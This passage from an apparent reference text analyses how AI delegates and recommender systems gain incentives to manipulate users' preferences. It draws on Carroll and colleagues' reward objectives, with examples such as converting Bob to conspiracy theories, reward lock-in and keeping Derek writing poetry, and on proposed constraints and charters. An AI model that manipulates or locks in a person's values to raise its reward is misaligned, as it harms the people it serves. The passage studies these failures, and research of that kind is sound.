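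A defender of real-time reward could say that the −100 must be wrong. If conversion is bad for Bob, his first rating should reflect all the time he will spend as a conspiracy theorist, so it should be more negative for longer plans. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to compensate, the natural Bob could respond, and this could go on forever. That is a fair answer if each Bob is adjusting his ratings to outweigh the other's. But the natural Bob might instead be giving his honest opinion of those later years, and real-time reward can't count that opinion because it judges each year only by the ratings Bob gives during that year.

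Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's but feels very different. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energized she favours nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, although Carroll and colleagues note that this may be paternalistic. A formula that uses only the ratings and the chances of moving between states treats the two cases alike. Mara's weighting formula also uses connectedness, but it still can't distinguish them if the two changes are equally large. To tell Bob's case from Diana's, a delegate needs to know how the new values came about, or whether they are better.

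### Why planning further ahead can make influence pay

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting with finitely many situations and no randomness. The person starts in the first of two possible cognitive states. In some situation that the system can reach, one particular action moves her permanently into the second. Suppose the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after this change than it ever could without it. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximises real-time reward includes the change.

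Changing someone does limited harm at first, while the gain keeps adding up. If persuading Mara to love pensions causes her 30 units of irritation, and afterwards she is happier by 1 unit a month than she could otherwise be, a delegate that plans more than thirty months ahead will persuade her.

The condition that she can never go back is strong. Bob doesn't meet it, since he recovers when the system stops influencing him, although influencing him is still worthwhile for the system. If people often recover and the system takes a loss each time it has to change them again, influence may never be worthwhile.

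Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence. Clickbait earns a high rating now but leaves people disillusioned with later recommendations, so a system that ignores the future will always serve it. A system that plans further ahead will mostly avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But in Carroll and colleagues' example, even that system's best policy is to serve clickbait at the last step, because there are no later recommendations for it to affect.

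### Derek becomes a poet

Real-time reward lets the system choose who will rate its work. An objective called initial reward may seem safer because it uses the person's first cognitive state to rate every step.

In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it and rate each step of that life at −10. The ambitious Derek approves of those steps, so the policy that maximises initial reward makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him forever. Over forty steps, his ratings as a poet total −400. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the example could make this total as bad as one likes.

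The life Derek wants most turns him into someone who hates it, even though the assistant isn't trying to change his values. A delegate that buys A her studio could change Mara in the same way if her desire for security comes from years of struggling to sell paintings.

In other cases, initial reward gives the system a reason to prevent change, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one and to convert him again if he stops being one. Asking him about his preferences every year might not help, because he would keep asking to stay as he is.

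Their example from the cooking game *Overcooked* is milder. The player starts out caring only about delivering plates of food, but enjoys a task more the more they do it. A robot partner that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise the score, because the player might learn to like doing it.

This makes the originating-stage rule worse than it looked earlier. B could cancel A's task, which limited A's authority. But a delegate can keep Mara away from financial advice so that she never comes to want a pension and never cancels the task.

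### How far the objectives match the rules

In each objective so far, the system maximises the sum of R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t. The objectives differ in which θ they use. The table includes two more objectives, privileged reward and final reward. H is the number of steps.

| Objective | State that rates step t | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | θₜ, the state at that step | present stage |
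| Initial reward | θ₀, the first state | originating stage |
| Privileged reward | θ*, one state chosen as correct | idealized stage |
| Final reward | θ_H, the last state | none of the five |

The match between the present-stage rule and real-time reward is the loosest. A system that maximises real-time reward counts B's and C's future ratings in full from the beginning, so it has a reason to produce a B who is easy to please. A delegate that follows the present stage acts on what A wants now, and plans for B's happiness only as far as A cares about it. It would leave the natural Bob alone, because he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. In the model's terms, it maximises initial reward but resets the initial state whenever the person changes. It would encourage Derek to become a poet, and stop once he disliked it.

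Initial reward is closer to the originating stage, but it covers everything the system does, while an originating stage controls only the task it began. Privileged reward could use the ratings of any state, including an ordinary one. Carroll and colleagues consider coherent extrapolated volition similar to privileged reward, but they mostly set aside states that no policy could bring about, which probably include an idealized Mara. Choosing θ* also doesn't move the person towards it, so if θ* is the ambitious Derek, the system still creates the unhappy one.

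Equal counting isn't among the eight objectives they compare, but it has a similar weakness. A choice can create a stage that then counts in its favor, as Aneri's police career did.

Two of the other objectives aim to remove the incentive directly. One rates each step by the states the person would have gone through if the system had done nothing. The system can't influence which selves rate it, but it still makes Derek a poet, because he would have stayed ambitious without it. The other maximises real-time reward but permits only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been without the system. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only such policy is to do nothing, and this restriction would rule out most of what a good tutor or therapist is for.

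### "I'll be glad I did it"

Final reward has some appeal because people often judge their choices better in hindsight, but it gives the system even more freedom to manipulate. With Bob, the system needs only one step, because converting him changes the only preferences that count. With Derek, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, apparently so that his ambitious self returns and approves of the years his other self hated.

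Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to a common way of training chatbots, in which raters compare finished answers and developers reward the kind the raters prefer. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so it can do well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

Final reward relies on a familiar kind of reasoning that Harman (2009) examined in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. In one example, she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should. This seems sensible in that case, but suppose a drug would lead her into terrible choices while warping her perceptions so that she was happy with them. She would be glad she had taken it, but that is no reason to take it. The converted Bob is in much the same position as she would be after taking the drug.

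A designer might therefore count later approval only when it is reasonable and doesn't come from misleading evidence. Harman argues that even this kind of approval can fail to justify the earlier choice. In Harman's example, a fourteen-year-old girl knows that if she has a baby now, she will love the child and be glad it exists. Her later preference would be reasonable, but she should still wait.

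The reasoning seems to rest on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer something later, when you are in no worse a position to judge, you should prefer it now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth stays the same. But what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom you love, and the girl doesn't yet love this child.

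If she waits, she will love a later child just as much, so she will be glad either way. The reasoning can't always be right, then, because it would support both options. But Harman thinks this objection misses the main mistake. When people expect to be glad either way, they tend to conclude that either choice would be reasonable, but having a baby at fourteen is not a reasonable choice.

Harman extends the point to someone who could join the army reserves in peacetime. He would become tougher and more respectful of authority, and come to value those traits. She denies that this is a reason to join, though she admits the mistake is less obvious here. This case is the most like Mara's. Love for a particular child explains well why a preference can be reasonable only afterwards, but it is less clear that a growing taste for security works the same way.

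On Harman's account, later gladness is useful when it indicates that a choice is best in the ways the person should care about when choosing. A learns something that matters to her too if C will be glad of the pension because it pays for heating, but much less if C will be glad only because she has stopped caring about painting.

### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective of their own that gives no single state the final say. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

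EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward that state θ expects from policy π. The system must pick a passing policy that it couldn't improve for any state without making it worse for another. The combined objective is called ParetoUD.

This protects Bob, because his natural state vetoes conversion, but it also leaves Diana on the couch. Mara's fund stays wherever it starts, because B and C would veto a switch to the studio and A would veto a switch to the pension. Even the deal that combined the studio with a flat next to her sister's would fail, because B loses 0.5 by her own preferences alone and could block it.

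States that may never exist also have a veto. Θ includes every state that some policy could produce, so an honest delegate's actions would need the approval of a fanatical Mara whom only a brainwashing delegate could create. Excluding such states would help, but someone would have to decide which ones are illegitimate, and the objective was meant to avoid that decision.

Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes ParetoUD, so the objective would often recommend it. Doing nothing does always pass the first half of the objective, but the second half excludes it whenever some other policy is better for one state and worse for none.

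An example from Carroll and colleagues shows that ParetoUD can recommend harmful influence. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so ParetoUD recommends making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, but he rates his days at −5, down from −1, because he is anxious and still missing his target. The calm Charlie likes the extra water, and the anxious Charlie would be anxious with or without it, so neither rating includes the harm of becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions in their model can't directly rate a change from one reward function to another.

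### Can other conditions prevent manufactured endorsement?

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. On their proposal, a system works to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five conditions:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
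- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be with the whole course when she judges it from her last preference state.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences may move from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't increase, on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty tells the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

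Reflective endorsement, like final reward, relies on the last Mara's judgment, but it treats her approval as a condition rather than the goal. Once she is satisfied enough, the system gains nothing from further approval. But if a plan scores well on estimated well-being and the last Mara would reject it, the system could make the plan acceptable by changing her mind. Whether the proposal prevents manufactured endorsement therefore depends on the other four conditions.

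Epistemic integrity would stop the system from converting Bob with false theories. It wouldn't stop the delegate from showing Mara true but one-sided stories about poor artists, unless those stories gave her a false idea of how common such poverty is.

Inner coherence may even favour manipulation, since a convert can have fewer inner conflicts than someone with doubts. Empowerment also leaves room for manipulation, because it requires the system to protect Mara's options when her preferences are hard to read, and a successful manipulator makes them easy to read.

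That leaves most of the work to bounded influence. The gap at time t is the distance between Mara's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Kanwal and Tran cap both the sum of these gaps over time and the gap at each step. As written, the second cap limits Mara's distance from the baseline, no matter how slowly that distance grew, though they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. It protects well against thirty years of gentle persuasion, but it could also forbid a teacher's lasting effect on a student.

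Comparing averages can also miss a delegate's influence. Suppose A would prefer the studio by 6 under the baseline. A delegate could toss a coin to decide whether to turn her into someone who prefers the studio by 14 or someone who prefers the pension by 2, and the average would still be 6. Her influence score under the formula would then be zero, and either resulting Mara may endorse what happened to her. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would reveal the influence, and Carroll and colleagues define influence that way.

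The baseline matters just as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI teacher might be compared with a human tutor, which seems sensible. But if Mara's delegate is compared with an ordinary pension salesman, the conditions would allow it to push her as hard as he would. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the limits and the ways of measuring distance for later work, and don't claim that their conditions are the only correct ones. The conditions would probably stop crude manipulation, but without a well-chosen baseline and strict limits, they wouldn't reliably stop a delegate that influences someone gradually by telling the truth selectively.

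### Averaging over the self a nudge would create

Pettigrew's theory of choice suggests another test for a nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that makes someone more likely to pick one of them. When a nudge would change a person's values, the delegate can compare the weighted average of the utilities of that person's past, present and future selves with and without the nudge. The average includes both the self that exists before the nudge and the self it would create, so the later self's approval isn't enough to justify the nudge.

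Suppose the natural Bob has a weight of α and the converted Bob has a weight of 1 − α. Using their ratings for a single step, converting him scores −100α + 100(1 − α), and leaving him alone scores 10. Conversion therefore wins only if α is below 0.45. Under equal weights it loses, because it scores 0. But if the converted Bob were more fervent and rated the theories at +150, conversion would score 25 and win, so a manipulator could succeed by making him more fervent.

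Pettigrew gives more weight to selves whose values are close to the present self's. This would help protect Bob, because the converted Bob would get less weight. It would also count against nudging Diana, for the same reason. The delegate would have to fix the weights before the nudge, because the converted Bob would measure closeness from his own new values and approve of the change.

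## Can the rules be combined to avoid these failures?

The five rules fail in different places, so a delegate might hope to combine them and let one rule cover for another. A short argument, which is this reference's own and not a result from the literature, limits what any combination can achieve. It uses three properties:

- A rule is responsive if, whenever it ranks two options, it ranks them as the present stage's weighting does.
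- A rule is stable if its ranking of the same two options doesn't change without new information about them.
- A rule is decisive if it always ranks the two options.

When two stages' weightings disagree, no rule can be responsive, decisive and stable. Mara's case proves this. While she is A, her weighting puts the studio ahead by 2.24, so a responsive and decisive rule must rank the studio first. Once she is B, her weighting puts the pension ahead by 1.00, so the same rule must rank the pension first. The ranking has changed without any new information about either option, so the rule isn't stable.

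A rule can have any two of the properties. Following the present stage is responsive and decisive, and always choosing the pension is stable and decisive. Never ranking the pair is responsive and stable, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do with a fund.

| Rule | What it gives up in Mara's case | What else it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Present stage | stability | nothing further |
| Originating stage (A) | responsiveness, once Mara is B | stability, if B opens a task for the same fund |
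| Idealized stage (from A) | responsiveness, once Mara is B | stability, if the delegate idealizes her again later |
| Time-neutral aggregation | responsiveness, while Mara is A | stability, if the list of stages changes |
| Fixed policy (A's) | responsiveness, once Mara is B | decisiveness, where the policy has a gap |

The argument follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't measure how bad each failure is. A delegate counts as unresponsive whether it ignores B's wishes for a month or for thirty years. A combination of rules can still be worth having if it gives up each property only where losing it does little harm.

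### Moving only when every stage agrees

The most cautious combination lets the delegate move the fund only if the weightings of A, B and C all favour the move. This stops both kinds of pump. Each trade has to leave Mara better off as judged from every anchor, so no series of trades can leave her worse off as judged from any of them.

The rule gives up decisiveness. As under ParetoUD, which gave every possible self a veto, the fund stays wherever it starts, whether that is the studio or the pension. A's veto still counts when Mara is C and hasn't wanted to paint for decades. One of two women with identical lives and preferences could end up funding a studio and the other a pension, because of a form someone filled in at the start. An adviser who earns commission on pensions could keep Mara's money in one by enrolling her before anyone asks what she wants.

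John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, once argued that there is nothing inherently wrong with preferences that favour the current position. He withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, using the example of two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy most and John likes it least. John therefore vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would do better if each agreed in advance to give up his veto some of the time. With the right odds, they would have anchovy as often as before, but sometimes pepperoni instead of mushroom.

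Mara's stages have no such agreement to make when the only choices are a studio and a pension, because any move is worse for at least one of them. But suppose she already owns a studio with a leaking roof, worth 2 less to every stage than the one in the example, and the provider lets her change studios only by moving the money through the pension. Switching to a sound studio would leave every stage 1 better off after two fees. If the delegate asks about one step at a time, though, A vetoes the first step, because even the leaking studio beats the pension by 0.24 from her anchor, and B and C would veto the second. Mara therefore keeps the leaking studio, although all three stages would prefer the sound one.

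*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes avoiding money pumps from taking sure gains. Vetoes guarantee only the first. A delegate that proposes both steps to the stages as a single package would also get the sound roof, so this fault is fairly easy to repair. Choosing a package is harder when several would benefit everyone but the stages prefer different ones. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this "a bargaining problem".

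### Bargaining with stages who can't attend

If a person's stages form a group, as Pettigrew suggests, they could use game theory or a vote to settle their disagreements. A vote on the fund would go two to one for the pension but ignore how much each stage cares. Bargaining takes that into account, because a stage can give way on what matters less to her to get what matters more.

Every bargain needs a fallback, which is what happens if the parties don't agree. The earlier deal combined the studio with a flat next to Mara's sister. Each row of the table compares that same deal, including any fee, with a different fallback.

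| Fallback | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre and pension | +0.91 | +0.50 | +0.91 | nobody |
| City centre and studio | −0.82 | +2.00 | +4.82 | A |
| Flat and pension | +1.74 | −1.50 | −3.91 | B and C |

In ordinary negotiations, the fallback is whatever each side can do alone. While Mara is young, only A can act, and if the talks fail she can stay in the city and buy the studio, so she has no reason to bargain (the second row). To give her one, someone has to decide that the fund stays in the pension until she has a deal. That decision favours B and C, and the delegate would need one of the other rules to justify it.

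B and C also need someone to speak for them. If one representative acts for all three stages, it is negotiating with itself. Separate representatives would help, but C's would have no client who could correct or dismiss it. The representatives may also disagree about the future. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that its contracts can fail when the parties expect different offers, but suggests that bets or insurance might then help. For example, if A is confident that C will have plenty to live on, she could promise to sell the studio if C runs short, expecting the promise to cost her very little. C's representative should probably accept only if the promise also binds B, who might otherwise have sold the studio and spent the proceeds by then.

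### Dividing authority by subject or by stakes

The delegate could apply each rule to a different kind of decision instead of asking the stages to agree. The present stage might decide what Mara eats and wears, an originating stage might keep control of a building project, and equal counting might govern money that has to last a lifetime. This limits the harm any one rule can do, and for most decisions nobody would dispute which rule applies.

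Mara's fund is one of the exceptions. A sees a studio as a place to work and part of her daily life, so the present stage should decide, while C sees it as a use of her savings. Classifying the decision more or less settles it, and the stages will disagree about the classification for the same reasons they disagree about the fund.

Dividing by stakes is less objective than it seems, because the size of the stakes depends on which stage the delegate asks. The choice about the fund matters by 6 to A, 2 to B and 6 to C. If the present stage can decide alone on anything that matters to her by less than 4, B can move the fund alone but A and C can't, so the stage who cares least has the most power. The delegate could use the largest stake that any stage has, but it would then need to forecast how much a tattoo would matter to Mara in old age before letting her get one. A limit in pounds is easier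 to apply but also easier to evade. If purchases above £5,000 need wider agreement, A can buy a £60,000 studio in 24 instalments of £2,500.

Reversibility is probably a better basis than either. If Mara can undo a choice, changing her mind wastes only two fees, but C can do nothing about a final purchase. A delegate could therefore follow the present stage on reversible choices and require wider agreement for the rest. People will still argue about borderline cases, because even a studio she can sell at any time uses up years she could have spent saving.

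### Waiting to see whether a change lasts

The delegate could also keep to an earlier decision until there is good reason to trust a new preference. The philosophers Michael Bratman and Richard Holton have asked when a person should reconsider a decision, mainly in cases of temptation.

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, imagines someone who limits themselves to one glass of wine at dinner so that they can work afterwards. At the table, they briefly prefer a second glass. Bratman thinks that people with limited time and attention should normally leave earlier decisions alone. If they do reconsider, their present preference normally wins, because keeping a policy for its own sake would be "policy worship". The exception is when they know that they will regret giving in and be glad if they hold out. Bratman also argues that the policy has a better claim to represent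 where the person stands, because it organises their life over time, while the wish for this one glass organises only the present moment.

This works well for wine, but it doesn't give A an advantage over B. B's wish for security will shape her decisions for 25 years, so it has the same kind of claim as A's wish for a studio. The regret test also depends on when the person looks back. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), Bratman's condition is whether the person is glad or sorry "at plan's end". If A plans to keep a studio for life, the person looking back is C, who will be sorry. But if Mara will return to painting as D, extending the plan by a few years reverses the answer.

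*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) calls this standpoint "twice-future" because it belongs to neither the self who forms the intention nor the self who acts on it. The paper offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and rebuilds the regret condition around whether people can trust themselves. Self-trust may be the right test for the wine case, but B could trust A's judgment of studios completely and still not want one.

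Holton distinguishes reconsidering a decision from revising it. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* argues that a resolution gives someone a reason not to reconsider when the prompt comes from the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. Once they do reconsider, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and they may reasonably revise it. In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) gives the example of a ship under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The defender could calculate the attacker's exact position and fire a single missile, but he expects more attacks and needs his attention for them, so he decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc. He is right not to reconsider, even though doing so would lead him to a more precise plan. Holton allows exceptions. For example, someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, should reconsider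 when the thirst becomes terrible.

People find it hard to keep a question closed, because asking whether to reopen it already starts to reopen it. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the intention not to reconsider just as easily as it weakens the original intention. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that extra reasons for holding firm won't be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. A delegate can keep the question closed more easily, since it doesn't share Mara's temptation and can refuse to discuss the fund until Monday. Refusing overrides her until then, but she will probably be grateful if the wish was a passing one.

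The harder cases are those in which two sensible habits conflict. Ginet, reviewing Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, shows this with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A toxin would make you ill for a day, and someone will pay you a fortune on Tuesday if on Monday you sincerely intend to drink it on Wednesday. By Wednesday you have the money, so the habit of reconsidering a resolution when the reason for it has gone would lead you to think again. That conflicts with the habit of holding firm against a reluctance you foresaw.

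B is in a similar position. A wanted the studio because she loved painting, and that reason is gone. But A also foresaw that B would want a pension, and resolved to resist. Ginet suggests that ordinary resolutions differ from the toxin case because the person making one judges that a later change of mind would be a mistake. A does judge this about B, but by her own values, so under Ginet's suggestion the stage that made the resolution still sets the weights.

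A waiting period avoids some of this by looking only at how long the new preference lasts. The wish for half an hour on social media was gone within 26 minutes, while B's wish for a pension lasts 25 years, so a year's wait would separate the two. If B's loss of 2 builds up evenly over those 25 years, she loses only 0.08 during the wait, much less than a single fee. But the woman who spent a decade in a cult also had a lasting preference. A delegate that waits a year will follow the cult's values for the other nine. One that waits more than ten years will protect her, but will also keep B out of her pension for 40% of middle age. The delegate can't tell from duration alone which of these women it is serving. A would also happily set the wait at forty years, which would turn the waiting period into a fixed policy.

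The delegate could instead move the fund only when the present stage's weighting favours the move by more than some margin.

| Margin | If the fund starts as a pension | If the fund starts as a studio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | studio for A, pension for B and C | studio for A, pension for B and C |
| 1.5 | studio for A and B, pension for C | studio for A and B, pension for C |
| 2.5 | pension throughout | studio for A and B, pension for C |
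| 3.5 | pension throughout | studio throughout |

A small margin gives the same results as following the present stage, including the two wasted fees if the fund starts as a pension. A large margin prevents any change to the fund, as requiring agreement does. Mara's figures give no basis for choosing a margin between the two.

### A charter for an AI agent

In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a 2026 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Schrage combines several of these ideas in a proposal for AI agents at work. The paper opens with a chief financial officer who clears seventeen of an agent's recommendations after midnight. Schrage asks whether the agent has obeyed the strategic self who set the quarter's priorities or the exhausted self who wanted an empty queue. He argues that, by default, an agent sides with whichever self is giving the instructions.

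His remedy is a charter, a standing set of instructions that the user writes in advance. The charter's authority comes from how the user wrote it: after reflection, as an explicit commitment, at a distance from temptation, and with a willingness to have it judged by later outcomes. He doesn't claim that the self who writes it is superior to the others. In his main example, the officer's charter tells the agent to flag any supplier's renewal that exceeds 5% before accepting it. At 11pm, the officer tells the agent to push one through anyway. The agent logs the conflict and raises it for someone to settle, rather than complying or refusing.

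Schrage's sample charter also limits how the user can change course. For important decisions, the agent should ask what has changed in the user's assumptions, criterion for success, constraints or trade-offs, rather than just ask for confirmation. If nothing has changed, it should say so. The user can still reverse earlier decisions. Schrage worries that an agent that followed old preferences too closely would stop people from becoming anyone they hadn't already committed to being.

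This is a proposal, and Schrage has no data yet on whether anyone decides better with a charter or would put up with one. He says that he borrows the vocabulary of game theory without doing the mathematics, and he predicts how people who use such charters will come to differ from people who let agents bypass their judgment.

The conditions of authorship help in the officer's case, because the officer meets them in the morning and probably doesn't at 11pm. They don't help Mara's delegate choose between A and B, because both can reflect calmly, commit themselves explicitly and accept later scrutiny. B can also truthfully say, when asked what has changed, that she now cares more about security. If A and B each write a charter, someone has to rank the charters, just as someone had to rank their competing tasks.

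It is also unclear who settles a logged conflict. Schrage leaves it to "the principal", meaning the person the agent serves, but he also argues that the principal is several selves. If the officer settles it at 11pm, the present stage decides. If the agent waits until 9am, the charter's author has a better chance, but a renewal that lapses at midnight will already be gone, so the agent will in effect have refused it by waiting. A charter can include override rights, so its author could name a colleague to decide, but choosing the judge gives the author a good deal of influence over the result. The 5% limit also has the usual weakness of a threshold. A supplier who knows about it can ask for a 4.9% increase each time, and after ten renewals the price will have risen by 61% without an entry in the log.

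The log may be the most useful part. If the officer later reviews twenty late-night overrides and reverses eighteen, the agent has good evidence that these were lapses. If she upholds eighteen, her priorities have probably changed. With such a record, a delegate could base the waiting period on evidence about the person it serves.

It would help C much less. In Schrage's scheme, a self exists only insofar as it can bind the others, and the log records conflicts between instructions that people have given. While Mara is young, C can't bind anyone and has given no instructions. If A's charter permits the studio and A asks for it, the agent will spend C's pension and log no conflict.
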